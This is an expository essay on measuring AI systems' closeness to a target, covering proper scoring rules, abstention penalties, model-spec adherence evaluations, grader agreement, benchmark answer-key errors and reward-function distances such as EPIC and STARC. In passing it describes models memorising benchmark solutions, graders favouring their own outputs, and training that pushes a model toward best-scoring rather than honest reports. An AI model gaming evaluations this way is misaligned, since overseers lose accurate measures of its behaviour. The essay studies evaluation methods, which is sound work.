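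The ranked probability score is strictly proper. For a system that is certain of one answer, it equals the number of steps from that answer to the truth. Since there are 8 planets, certainty in 9 scores 1, while certainty in 9 billion scores almost 9 billion. But Oddie's theorem applies to this score too, and the conflict appears when a system divides its belief among several answers. Suppose there are five ordered outcomes and the third is true.

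| Belief | *F*(1) to *F*(4) | RPS | Average distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half on the first, half on the fifth | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Half on the first, half on the second | 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

The truth has *V* values of 0, 0, 1 and 1. The rows differ only in that half of the belief has moved from the fifth outcome, two steps from the truth, to the second, which is one step away and had no belief before. Substitution requires the score to improve, but it gets worse. Weak proximity also fails, in a different comparison. The first and fifth outcomes are equally close to the truth, but moving all the belief to the first raises the score from 1 to 2.

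The score in the table gets worse because the system that puts all its probability on the first two outcomes is certain that the answer is at most 2, which is false. That error adds a full point to its penalty. The system that puts its probability on the first and fifth outcomes makes four errors of one half, and each adds a quarter of a point.

If we use absolute differences instead of squares, the score becomes the average distance in the last column, which satisfies both parts of proximity. However, reporting your honest probabilities no longer always gives you the best expected score. *Accuracy and Verisimilitude* (Schoenfield, 2022) gives the example of someone whose evidence supports a probability of 0.9 for eight planets and 0.1 for one planet, and excludes every other number. She would expect a better score if she moved the 0.1 to seven planets, because seven is close to the answer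 she considers most likely.

| Report | Expected average distance | Expected RPS | RPS if there are 8 planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on eight, 0.1 on one | 1.26 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 on eight, 0.1 on seven | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

Scoring by average distance gives the forecaster a reason to report some belief that there are seven planets, even though her evidence rules that out. The ranked probability score gives her no such reason, because she expects a worse score if she reports anything other than what she believes. It still takes distance into account, so if there are eight planets, it ranks a forecaster who put 0.1 on seven above one who put 0.1 on one.

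### Weakening proximity

Schoenfield keeps propriety but rejects Oddie's version of proximity as too strong. Oddie's version considers only the belief in the truth and the closeness of the rest, but she argues that how evenly a system spreads its belief over falsehoods also matters. Her weaker condition for ordered quantities applies to two systems that differ only by swapping their beliefs in two outcomes on the same side of the truth. The system with more belief in the outcome closer to the truth must score better. The ranked probability score satisfies this condition. The five-outcome example is not a counterexample, because it moves belief from one side of the truth to the other.

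She supports evenness with an argument about betting. Suppose a bet pays 1 if a statement is true, and its price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who believes the statement to degree *x* buys the bet whenever the price is below *x*. If the statement is false, the buyer loses the price, so the expected loss is *x*²/2. Someone who believes each of two falsehoods to degree 1/2 therefore loses 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4 on average, while someone who is certain of one and has no belief in the other loses 1/2. This is a good reason to use squared errors when nobody knows which decisions will depend on the beliefs. If the likely decisions are known, the argument supports a score based on those decisions instead.

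Schoenfield's results also require weights on the right statements. Giving equal weight to every range, such as "between two and four planets", can fail to favor the closer of two wrong answers. If there can be one to four planets and the true number is one, certainty in three and certainty in four are each wrong about six of the ten ranges, even though three is closer. Three is in more ranges than four, so certainty in three means believing more false ranges. Putting the weight on statements of the form "at most *k*" avoids this problem.

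Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, also rejects proximity. He proposes weighted sums of any strictly proper score, with weights that reflect what the people concerned want to know. Suppose it will be rainy and windy. One forecaster divides her belief equally among the three false combinations of rain and wind, and another is certain of rain without wind. If rain and wind have equal weight, the forecasters' Brier penalties are 0.44 and 0.50, so the first does better, even though she puts a third of her belief in the state that is wrong about both. Dunn accepts this result because the second forecaster is certain of something false. For someone who only needs to know whether to take an umbrella, all the weight belongs on rain, and the second forecaster does better.

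A case from the history of medicine shows how much the weights can matter. In *Accuracy-first epistemology and scientific progress*, Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson consider Ignaz Semmelweis's discovery that fewer women caught childbed fever when doctors washed their hands. He thought particles from corpses caused the disease, but the real cause was microbes. A doctor of the time might give a probability of 0.2 to the disease travelling on hands and 0.01 to microbes causing it, and treat the two as independent. After accepting the evidence, the doctor would be certain that hands carried the disease but no more confident that microbes caused it.

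The Brier score over all 16 statements rises from 6.65 to 7.84, so the doctor seems to have moved away from the truth. The score rises because the doctor's belief in the false theory that something other than microbes travels on hands goes from 0.198 to 0.99. If only "hands", "microbes" and their negations count, the score falls from 3.24 to 1.96. Lewis and colleagues use the case to argue that accuracy, as the standard scores measure it, cannot be the only thing that makes beliefs better.

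### A proper score for any distance

Schoenfield proved her results only for certain kinds of distance and left open whether every finite set of states has a proper score that rewards closeness to the truth. McCutcheon's *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy* proves that every such set does. His score is a weighted sum of log scores, one for each pair of states, calculated with that pair merged into a single state. Closer pairs get more weight. When a pair includes the truth, belief in the other member counts as belief in the truth, so belief in states near the truth earns more credit than belief in distant ones. The sum is proper because each log score in it is proper.

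McCutcheon's condition is stronger than Schoenfield's. It requires the score to improve whenever belief moves from a state further from the truth to a closer one, as long as the closer state does not end up with more belief than the further one had. This covers the move in the five-outcome example, but the condition applies only if the system has some belief in the truth. The table therefore uses a modified example in which both systems give the third outcome 0.2. The weight on each pair is 1 ÷ (1 + distance), which McCutcheon gives as one possible choice.

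| Belief | RPS | McCutcheon's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 on the first, 0.2 on the third, 0.4 on the fifth | 0.64 | 5.22 |
| 0.4 on the first, 0.4 on the second, 0.2 on the third | 0.80 | 5.04 |

Both scores are strictly proper and sensitive to distance, but they rank these systems in opposite orders. Requiring a score to be proper and to have some form of sensitivity to distance is therefore not enough to determine a ranking.

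McCutcheon's score avoids Oddie's theorem because it has no upper bound and does not add up symmetric penalties on individual statements. Oddie had considered dropping only the bound and found that it did not help. The drawback of having no bound is that, whenever there are at least three states, a system with no belief in the truth gets an infinite penalty, so certainty in 9 planets ties with certainty in 9 billion. McCutcheon leaves open whether a bounded score could satisfy his condition.

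### Giving up propriety

Weighting each error by how far the answer is from the truth also makes the Brier score sensitive to distance. Douven proves that any such rule is improper if the weights grow with distance. Under the rule he gives as an example, David expects a penalty of 0.123 if he reports his actual beliefs about the student's grade (0.1, 0.5 and 0.4), but 0.118 if he reports 0.146, 0.548 and 0.306.

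If David adopted the better-scoring beliefs and repeated the process, he would end up at about 0.083, 0.833 and 0.083, after 442 steps. Emma and Frank would end up at the same point, whatever evidence they started with. Douven concludes that nobody should use these rules to revise their own beliefs, but he accepts them for judging past forecasts by people who did not know the rule. Hiding the rule would not help a developer who trained a model on such a score, because training would still move the model towards whatever reports score best.

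*Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence* (Mărginean, 2026) defends a single score for both closeness to the truth and degree of belief. Mărginean argues against proximity and rejects Oddie's premise that statements closer to the truth must weigh more. He also scores only mutually exclusive statements, such as the four complete states of the weather. This removes "hot" and "rainy" from the sum and blocks Oddie's proof. He chooses the weights after the truth is known. In the weather example, he gives no weight to the two states with one error and some weight to the state with two.

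This proposal does not preserve propriety, although Mărginean requires it. Suppose the true state and its opposite each have half the weight, and a system's beliefs are 0.5 in "hot and rainy", 0.3 in "hot and dry" and 0.2 in "cold and rainy". Its expected Brier penalty is 0.215 if it reports these beliefs honestly, but 0.206 if it reports 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. The score does satisfy both parts of Oddie's proximity in this four-state example. Mărginean also wants certainty in "hot and dry" to rank above an even split between "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy", but the two tie because neither state has any weight.

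### Scoring with abstention

Many tests of language models ask for a single answer instead of degrees of belief, and give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this grading rewards guessing. A model that is 10% confident gains a tenth of a point on average by answering and nothing by saying "I don't know".

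A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points and abstaining scores 0. A model with confidence *p* expects *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, we set *c* ÷ (1 + *c*) equal to *t* and solve for *c*:

*c* = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*).

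The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the threshold in the instructions, so that a model can decide when to answer.

The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. Suppose that on 100 questions, one system gets 60 right and 40 wrong, while another gets 50 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 40. If each wrong answer loses *c* points, their scores are 60 − 40*c* and 50 − 10*c*, which are equal when *c* is 1/3, corresponding to a threshold of 25%. The system that always answers ranks higher at thresholds below 25% and lower at thresholds above it.

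Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, used this kind of penalty in its 2025 test of factual knowledge, *AA-Omniscience*. A wrong answer subtracts as many points as a correct one adds, so answering is worthwhile when a model is more than 50% confident.

An abstention penalty reveals less about a system's beliefs than a strictly proper score does. With a threshold of 75%, systems that are 76% and 99% confident should both answer, and they get the same score if they are right. A penalty with threshold *t* is equivalent to offering Schoenfield's bet at a price of *t*, since the buyer gains 1 − *t* or loses *t*, the same ratio as the penalty rule's 1 to *t* ÷ (1 − *t*). Averaging the results over all prices from 0 to 1 gives a version of the Brier score, which therefore distinguishes 76% from 99%. Neither method accounts for how wrong an answer is, so to penalise an answer of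 9 billion planets more than an answer of 9, a test designer would have to make the penalty grow with the error.

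## Estimating distance from a target written in prose

Scores for degrees of belief compare them with a known answer, but a document such as OpenAI's Model Spec does not supply that answer. One of its rules is that the assistant should be rationally optimistic, and someone has to decide whether a message to a student who has failed an exam meets that rule.

### From a document to a score

Researchers usually measure this distance by splitting the text into clauses, writing prompts that test the clauses, collecting a model's responses, having people or other models grade them, and combining the grades. Guo and Wolfe at OpenAI and the independent audit *SpecEval* both use this method. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, instead looked for prompts that expose problems in the text itself. The table shows how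 each study tested models against the Model Spec.

| | *SpecEval* | Zhang and colleagues | Guo and Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses | 46 statements | none (graders read the whole text) | 225 clauses |
| Prompts | 920, with 20 per statement | samples of 1,000 requests that set two values against each other | 596 short, everyday conversations |
| Responses | one per prompt, with no random sampling | one from each of five OpenAI models | one per prompt, sampled |
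| Graders | the developer's own model, or three models averaged | three models, by majority vote | GPT-5 Thinking, median of five grades |
| Result | share of responses that comply | share of requests that some or all models fail | share of responses that comply |

The way researchers choose test prompts can favour some models over others. In *SpecEval*, GPT-4.1 wrote the prompts, answered them and graded its own answers from 1 to 5. The researchers then chose prompts with a spread of grades so that the test would include failures. The resulting score does not estimate how often a model breaks rules in ordinary use. It may also put GPT-4.1 at a disadvantage, because the test includes prompts it had done badly on, and nobody searched for the other models' weak points.

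The cut-off between passing and failing can also reverse a ranking. Guo and Wolfe's grader grades each response from 1 to 7, and only 6 and 7 count as compliant. If one model gets a 5 on every prompt, and another gets a 7 on half of them and a 1 on the rest, the second has the higher pass rate (50% against 0%), but the first has the higher average grade (5 against 4).

The headline scores in *SpecEval*, 0.816 for Anthropic, 0.759 for OpenAI and 0.64 for Google, each measure a company's model against that company's own document. They therefore don't rank the companies by distance from a common target, and a company could raise its score by publishing easier rules. Google's document was a list of 23 rules for Sparrow, a research system from 2022. Only OpenAI's document came with examples of good and bad responses, so the researchers wrote examples for the other two, and the graders used them.

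### What developers report about their own models

In Guo and Wolfe's test of 596 prompts, GPT-5 Thinking passed 89%, GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%, GPT-5.3 Instant 84%, GPT-5 Instant 82%, OpenAI o3 80% and GPT-4o 72%. GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-4o differ by about 100 prompts, which is too large a gap to be chance. They also scored highest and lowest, respectively, in almost every section of the document, so their order hardly depends on how much each section counts. GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking differ by only about 12 prompts. Each pass rate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a different selection of prompts might have reversed these two.

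The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, is also the model with the highest score. In *SpecEval*, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both graded their own responses slightly more generously than other graders did. To check their grading instructions, Guo and Wolfe had people label sample responses and reviewed every case where the grader disagreed, but they don't report how often it disagreed.

Anthropic tests its models against its constitution, the document that describes how it wants them to behave. In July 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on adherence, and it also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 adheres better than Sonnet 4.6. *Constitutional Adherence*, an unofficial summary of the method, describes a model that invents situations covering 40 areas of the constitution and looks for cases where the constitution's guidance differs from what a generally well-behaved model would do.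 These cases better measure adherence to the constitution itself, since any polite model would pass many ordinary prompts.

Grades in Anthropic's test run from −3 for a clear violation to +3. Averaging such grades lets good behaviour in one conversation cancel a violation in another. A model graded −3 once and +3 once would tie with a model graded 0 twice, although only the first clearly broke a rule.

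### How far graders agree

Two graders who pass most responses will often agree by chance. Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The agreement statistic κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two graders each pass 90% of responses, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 86%, κ is only (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22.

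Zhang and colleagues had three models grade the same 5,000 responses. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro to 36.5% and o3 to 35.5%. Pairs of graders agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, compared with the 51% to 54% expected by chance. Across all three, a version of κ for several graders was 0.42, which researchers usually call moderate agreement.

The gap between the strictest and most lenient grader, 12.6 percentage points, is larger than most of the gaps between OpenAI's models in Guo and Wolfe's test. A strict grader that marked every model down equally would not change the ranking, but Zhang and colleagues found that each grader was stricter than the others in some cases and more lenient in others, so changing the grader could lower some models' scores more than others'.

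People did not agree any better in *SpecEval*. Three paid annotators graded 60 responses, and κ for the three pairs was 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02. The researchers attribute this to the high share of compliant responses, which can make κ low even when raw agreement is high. But a κ near 0 still means that the annotators agreed about as often as they would have by chance, given their pass rates. The researchers also point out that the model graders agreed with each annotator at least as well, on average, as the other annotators did. With human agreement this low, that is weak evidence that the model graders were right.

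### One set of grades, two distances

Even when the grades are fixed, the choice of distance measure can change the ranking. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, applied two measures to the same data. They gave language models 4,941 personal dilemmas and asked which of ten values, such as security and tradition, good advice should encourage, discourage or treat neutrally. The models' answers were the target. The models then wrote the advice, and a grader recorded which values it encouraged or discouraged.

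The first measure, macro-F1, calculates a score for each of the three labels and averages them:

F1 = 2 × correct uses ÷ (2 × correct uses + wrong uses + missed uses).

The second is the L1 distance. With "encourage" coded as 1, "neutral" as 0 and "discourage" as −1, it is the sum of the absolute differences divided by 20, the largest possible total for ten values. Advice that encourages a value the model labeled "discourage" therefore adds twice as much to the distance as advice that is neutral about it.

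Suppose that, according to a model, advice should encourage eight values, be neutral about one and discourage one. Response P encourages all ten. Response Q is right about the last two values but neutral about four of the eight it should encourage.

| | Macro-F1 (higher is closer) | L1 distance (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| Response P | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Response Q | 0.67 | 0.20 |

P never uses two of the three labels, which lowers its macro-F1 because each label counts for a third of the score, however rare it is. The L1 distance weights every value equally, so P's two errors add up to a smaller distance than Q's four.

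GPT-4o's advice was closer to its stated values when it answered directly than when it first wrote out its reasoning, as measured by both macro-F1 (0.451 against 0.422) and distance (0.169 against 0.179). On 500 dilemmas, Rakshit and colleagues also tried six methods in which other models corrected the reasoning, the advice or both. Across all eight methods, the two measures rank 2 of the 28 pairs differently.

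| | Macro-F1 | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Direct advice | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Advice after two rounds of corrected reasoning | 0.444 | 0.166 |
| Advice after uncorrected reasoning | 0.432 | 0.175 |
| Advice after one round of corrected reasoning | 0.431 | 0.172 |

The first two methods swap ranks when the measure changes, and so do the last two. The gaps are tiny, and the grader agreed only imperfectly with people (κ of about 0.62). In a blind comparison, people preferred advice after one round of correction to the uncorrected version 56.7% of the time, excluding ties. That agrees with the L1 distance, but with at most 60 comparisons, the difference from 50% could easily be chance.

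### Broken rules, unclear rules and contradictions

A low score can be the fault of the model or of the text. Three cases need different remedies:

- The model breaks a clear rule if its response fails on every reasonable reading of the text and another response would have passed.
- The text is ambiguous if the response passes on one reasonable reading and fails on another.
- The text contradicts itself if no possible response would pass.

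The version of the Model Spec that *SpecEval* used had a clear rule that a refusal should be a brief apology and a brief statement that the assistant could not help, usually in one sentence. When a prompt asked for a message to trick someone into entering personal details on a fake job site, GPT-4.1 refused in one sentence, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash added lectures. All three graders passed GPT-4.1 and failed the other two. These verdicts are reliable, though Anthropic and Google never promised to follow OpenAI's rule.

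Zhang and colleagues describe an ambiguous case in which a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. One grader, o3, passed the response because it contained no false statements. Another, Claude 4 Sonnet, failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it less accurate. The document requires factual accuracy, but that requirement does not settle whether omissions can make a list of true topics inaccurate.

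Contradictions are harder to prove. Zhang and colleagues looked for them by having models write more than 410,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph, without caveats, promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will halve its costs. Twelve models answered the requests, and a grader scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. The researchers used the spread of these scores to measure how much the models disagreed. They then checked the responses of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, counting a response as a failure if most graders found it non-compliant or unclear.

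| | Random requests | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that when five very different responses all fail, the problem is probably in the text. But failures of every kind are more common when responses disagree more. Among requests that at least one model failed, the share that all five failed was nearly constant across the three columns, at 4.6%, 5.9% and 6.2%. Models from one company may also share a fault. The share of requests that all five fail therefore helps researchers find cases worth reading, but it does not measure how often the document contradicts itself.

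The failure rate also depends heavily on the rule for combining the graders' votes. On the requests where the five OpenAI models disagreed most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, and 49.4% of the time if one grader's objection was enough to fail a response.

One contradiction that Zhang and colleagues report involves requests for potentially dangerous information that also has research uses. Answering breaks the safety rules, but refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions. This is a real contradiction only if no partial answer would satisfy both, and five failed attempts do not establish that.

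A model can also break a clear rule because the rule is badly worded. In another test from *SpecEval*, a user's friend lay unconscious beside a pool, and nobody there knew how to give CPR. Three models explained how. All the graders failed them because the rule on imminent harm told the assistant to admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice, even though the same rule began by telling it to try to prevent harm. Training a model to improve this score might make it less useful in an emergency.

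Documents can also be too coarse to separate responses that differ in quality. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all of OpenAI's models refused to explain how to make a firearm, and all passed. Some also offered legal ways to stay safe, but this did not raise their compliance scores.

### Averaging over the possible targets

If a text has several reasonable readings, we can treat each one as a candidate for the target and average the distances, as for the astronomer who was unsure how many planets there are:

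expected distance of *A* = Σ *P*(*t*) × *d*(*A*, *t*), summed over the candidates *t*,

where *P*(*t*) is the probability that *t* is the right target. Philosophers call the corresponding average of closeness expected truthlikeness, so a smaller expected distance means a higher expected truthlikeness.

In the weather example, suppose we know only that it is rainy and treat the four rainy states as equally likely. System A answers cold, rainy and windy, and System B answers cold, dry and windy. The table gives their distances from each of these states, first in the usual terms and then in the hot–minnesotan–arizonan vocabulary.

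| Candidate | A, usual terms | B, usual terms | A, new terms | B, new terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Hot, rainy, still | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cold, rainy, still | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A is expected to make one fewer error than B in the usual terms, but they tie in the new terms. Averaging handles uncertainty about which state is true, but we still have to choose which features to count.

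The same formula applies to the home-school request. Suppose one model writes the curriculum as asked, and another includes evolution and climate change anyway. If leaving topics out counts as inaccurate, only the first model fails. Otherwise only the second fails, because it ignored a permissible request. If the stricter reading has probability *p*, the first model's expected number of failures is *p* and the second's is 1 − *p*, so the first ranks closer whenever *p* is less than 1/2. This probability should come from evidence about what the document's writers meant. The share of graders who favour a reading is a poor substitute, since models with similar training may misread a rule in the same way.

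If the text contradicts itself, no model can have an expected distance of zero. Suppose 30% of prompts have no response that would pass. No model could then score above 70%, and a model that scored 63% would have passed 90% of the prompts that could be passed. Leaving out the impossible prompts gives a better measure of the model, but someone has to identify them first.

### Errors in the answer key

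Benchmarks with definite answers can also have faulty targets. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to check solutions to 500 programming problems. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

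Together, these faults could reverse a ranking. Suppose the faulty tests reject every solution except the one the test writers had in mind. A system that can solve 80% of the problems would score about 67%. A system that can solve only 70%, but has memorised the expected solutions to the faulty problems, would score about 75%. If neither system had memorised anything, the faulty tests would lower both scores by the same proportion and leave the order unchanged.

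Epoch AI, a research organisation, published a corrected version of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in June 2026. The update dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, and the hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50 at launch. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that tier, about one problem short of full marks. One remaining error in the answer key could account for the whole distance between the system and its target.

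### Whether the target must be fixed in advance

An audit can correct an answer key because mathematicians and programmers can usually agree on what is right. It is less clear when people may revise a target that describes good behaviour. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that we should call a system misaligned only by comparing it with a target fixed before we know the outcome. Otherwise, people can say after almost any harm that they never intended it, and no result could count as evidence that a system was aligned.

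His example is an AI system that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Its users would have welcomed the invention. If transformers later caused great harm, judging the system by its consequences would make it misaligned in retrospect, although its behaviour had not changed. He compares this with negligence law, where courts judge an action by what someone could have known at the time.

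The argument is persuasive for comparisons between systems. If people can choose the target after seeing the results, they can rank either system first. OpenAI's scores have a milder form of this problem because Guo and Wolfe graded GPT-4o against a version of the Model Spec that OpenAI wrote after training it. They acknowledge that this accounts for some of the improvement in later models. The scores correctly compare all six models with the newer text, but they do not measure how well OpenAI met the aims it had when it trained GPT-4o.

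The main objection is that people often discover from outcomes that a target is wrong. The fault in the CPR rule, for example, became obvious only when researchers read failed responses. A developer can keep both advantages by reporting the score against the old text, then revising the text and using the new version in later comparisons. A target fixed in advance can also refer to outcomes, for example by requiring that a system cause no serious injury within a year. That would be testable, although a system could still fail through bad luck.

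Großmann adds that fixing a target is difficult because human values conflict, are hard to infer from behaviour and change over time, partly through the influence of AI systems. He considers Gabriel and Keeling's reply, which is to align systems with principles produced by a fair process, but thinks this replaces the problem of finding the right values with that of defining a fair process. These difficulties undermine the claim that one system is closer to human values than another, but they do not prevent measuring which system is closer to a particular version of a particular document.

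### From the tested model to the deployed system

A test may use different instructions, tools and users from those a model meets in practice. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, describe deployed behaviour as

*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*),

where *M* is the trained model, *S* is the software around it, including its instructions, memory and tools, and *C* is the context, such as the users and the oversight they work under. In their example, two medical services use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes on the model's first reply. The other makes the model ask about allergies and current medicines before it recommends anything. The services behave differently although *M* is identical, so no measurement of *M* alone could tell them apart.

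To find out what existing tests cover, two outside coders scored 16 benchmarks on eight features of interaction with users. They agreed closely overall (κ = 0.87) but less on whether a benchmark tests how a model handles unclear requests (κ = 0.58). They found no benchmark that scores whether a response helps the user check it, for example by stating how uncertain it is.

The researchers also collected 180 transcripts from three models under four sets of instructions. Telling the models to help users check the answers raised one model to the top score on this feature and had no measurable effect on another. The models might therefore rank differently with those instructions than without them.

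The formula shows that tests of a model alone cannot guarantee how a deployed system will behave, but it does not show how often the surroundings change a ranking. If one model follows a document more closely than another under every set of instructions researchers try, that is evidence it will also do so under similar instructions. Developers can also test the complete product, which leaves only the context uncertain. Guo and Wolfe's prompts already include part of *S*, because they contain instructions from businesses that build on OpenAI's models.

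The gap in coverage may also be smaller than the audit suggests, because the eleven benchmarks in its main part do not include developers' tests of adherence to their own documents, and the behaviours listed in *SpecEval* include expressing uncertainty. Chan also counts incident reports from deployment as evidence of adherence, along with information about the processes developers follow. Incident reports involve real users and tools, but they are not a random sample of conversations, so they can show that a system breaks a rule without showing how often.

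## Whether a smaller distance means a better outcome

A system that is closer to its target can still make worse decisions, because an error matters only if it changes what the system does. Researchers have studied this mostly in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error.

The target there is a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the system can take. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each situation. Its return is the average total reward it earns, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by *γ*ᵗ, where *γ* is a discount factor below 1. Developers can rarely write down the reward they want (the true reward), so they train the system on a proxy. Regret is the true return of the best policy minus the true return of the policy chosen using the proxy.

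### One hundred actions

Suppose a system picks one of 100 actions. One is worth 10, 98 are worth 5 and one is worth nothing. Proxy Q gives every action its true value except the worthless one, which it scores at 11. Proxy P halves every value.

| | Average error | Largest error | True value of the top-scoring action | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy Q | 0.11 | 11 | 0 | 10 |
| Proxy P | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

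Q is on average more than 20 times as close to the target as P, but a system that maximises Q gets the worst possible result. P gives the wrong value for 99 actions, yet a system that maximises it still chooses the best action, because halving the values keeps them in order.

The largest error does limit regret. Let *ε* be the largest error, *a* the best action and *b* the action with the highest proxy score. Then

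true(*a*) ≤ proxy(*a*) + *ε* ≤ proxy(*b*) + *ε* ≤ true(*b*) + 2*ε*,

so regret is at most twice the largest error. No smaller multiple would do. If two actions are worth 1 and 0 and a proxy gives both 0.5, the system may pick the worthless one, for a regret of 1. There is no regret at all if every error is less than half the gap between the best action and the next best, which here means less than 2.5.

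For a system that takes many steps, an error of up to *ε* in each reward can add up to *ε* ÷ (1 − *γ*) in the return, where *γ* is the discount factor. The bound on regret is twice that, or 200*ε* when *γ* is 0.99.

The bound limits how bad a result can be, but it is a poor way to rank proxies. A proxy that multiplied every true value by 10 would have a largest error of 90 and no regret. A better distance would ignore differences, such as scale, that never affect a choice.

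### EPIC

Training a system on a proxy and measuring the true return is the obvious way to test the proxy, but it can mislead in both directions, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. The return may be low because training failed, even though the proxy is good, or high even though the proxy is bad. For example, if users prefer A to B and B to C, but the proxy ranks them A, C, B, the system correctly chooses A. If A is unavailable, it will choose C, although users prefer B.

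Their alternative, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares the two reward functions directly. It begins by removing potential shaping, which adds *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from situation *s* to *s*′, where Φ can be any function of the situation. Over a long run these additions cancel, apart from −Φ of the starting situation, which no policy can change. Shaping can therefore alter every reward without altering which policy is best. EPIC replaces each reward with

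*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γM*(*s*′) − *M*(*s*) − *γM̄*,

where *M*(*s*) is the average reward for leaving *s* by a random action to a random next situation, and *M̄* is the average of *M* over all situations. Any shaping now cancels exactly.

EPIC then calculates the correlation *ρ* between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen collection of steps, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − *ρ*) ÷ 2). Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so equivalent rewards have a distance of 0. The distance is about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

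In the example with 100 actions, the distance depends only on the correlation. It ranks the two models correctly, with P at 0 and Q at 0.74. But Q's distance is large only because 98 of the actions are worth the same. If 49 of them were worth 8 and the other 49 were worth 2, the same single error would give Q a distance of only 0.18, while its regret would still be 10.

Gleave and colleagues prove that

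regret ≤ 16 × *K* × (size of the true rewards) × distance ÷ (1 − *γ*).

The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, though the paper extends it to continuous cases. It applies to policies that are optimal for their own rewards, and *K* compares these policies with the coverage distribution. If an optimal policy makes some step half the time and the coverage distribution includes it once in a million, *K* is at least 500,000. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and their size, as the formula measures it, is 1. Regret then cannot exceed 2 ÷ (1 − *γ*) whatever the distance, so the bound is informative only for distances below 1 ÷ (8*K*).

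An experiment with a simulated maze shows why coverage matters. The researchers compared the true reward function with four learned ones and with "Mirage", which they designed to defeat the method. Mirage matches the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The table shows the EPIC distances for steps collected by a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two, followed by the true return after training.

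| Reward function | Random | Expert | Mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

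A policy trained on the true reward earned −5.2. For the four learned reward functions, a smaller distance went with a better return under every kind of coverage. Mirage has the smallest distance under random or expert coverage because neither policy visits the remote spot often, but a system trained on it performs very badly. Of the three kinds of coverage, only the mixture gives a distance that reveals this problem.

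### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC still counts some differences that cannot affect behaviour. Suppose an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. Paying 2 in one room and nothing in the other is worth the same, on average, as paying 1 in both. STARC distances ignore this difference as well. One version works as follows:

1. Average each reward over the situations the action can lead to, subtract the value of the current situation and add the discounted value of the next one. These values come from a fixed policy, such as acting at random.
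2. Divide the results by their overall size.
3. Measure the distance between the two reward functions that remain.

The distance is 0 exactly when both reward functions rank all policies in the same order. The regret bound covers any change of policy that does not lower the proxy return, even if neither policy is optimal. Such a change can lower the true return by at most

*U* × (best true return − worst true return) × distance,

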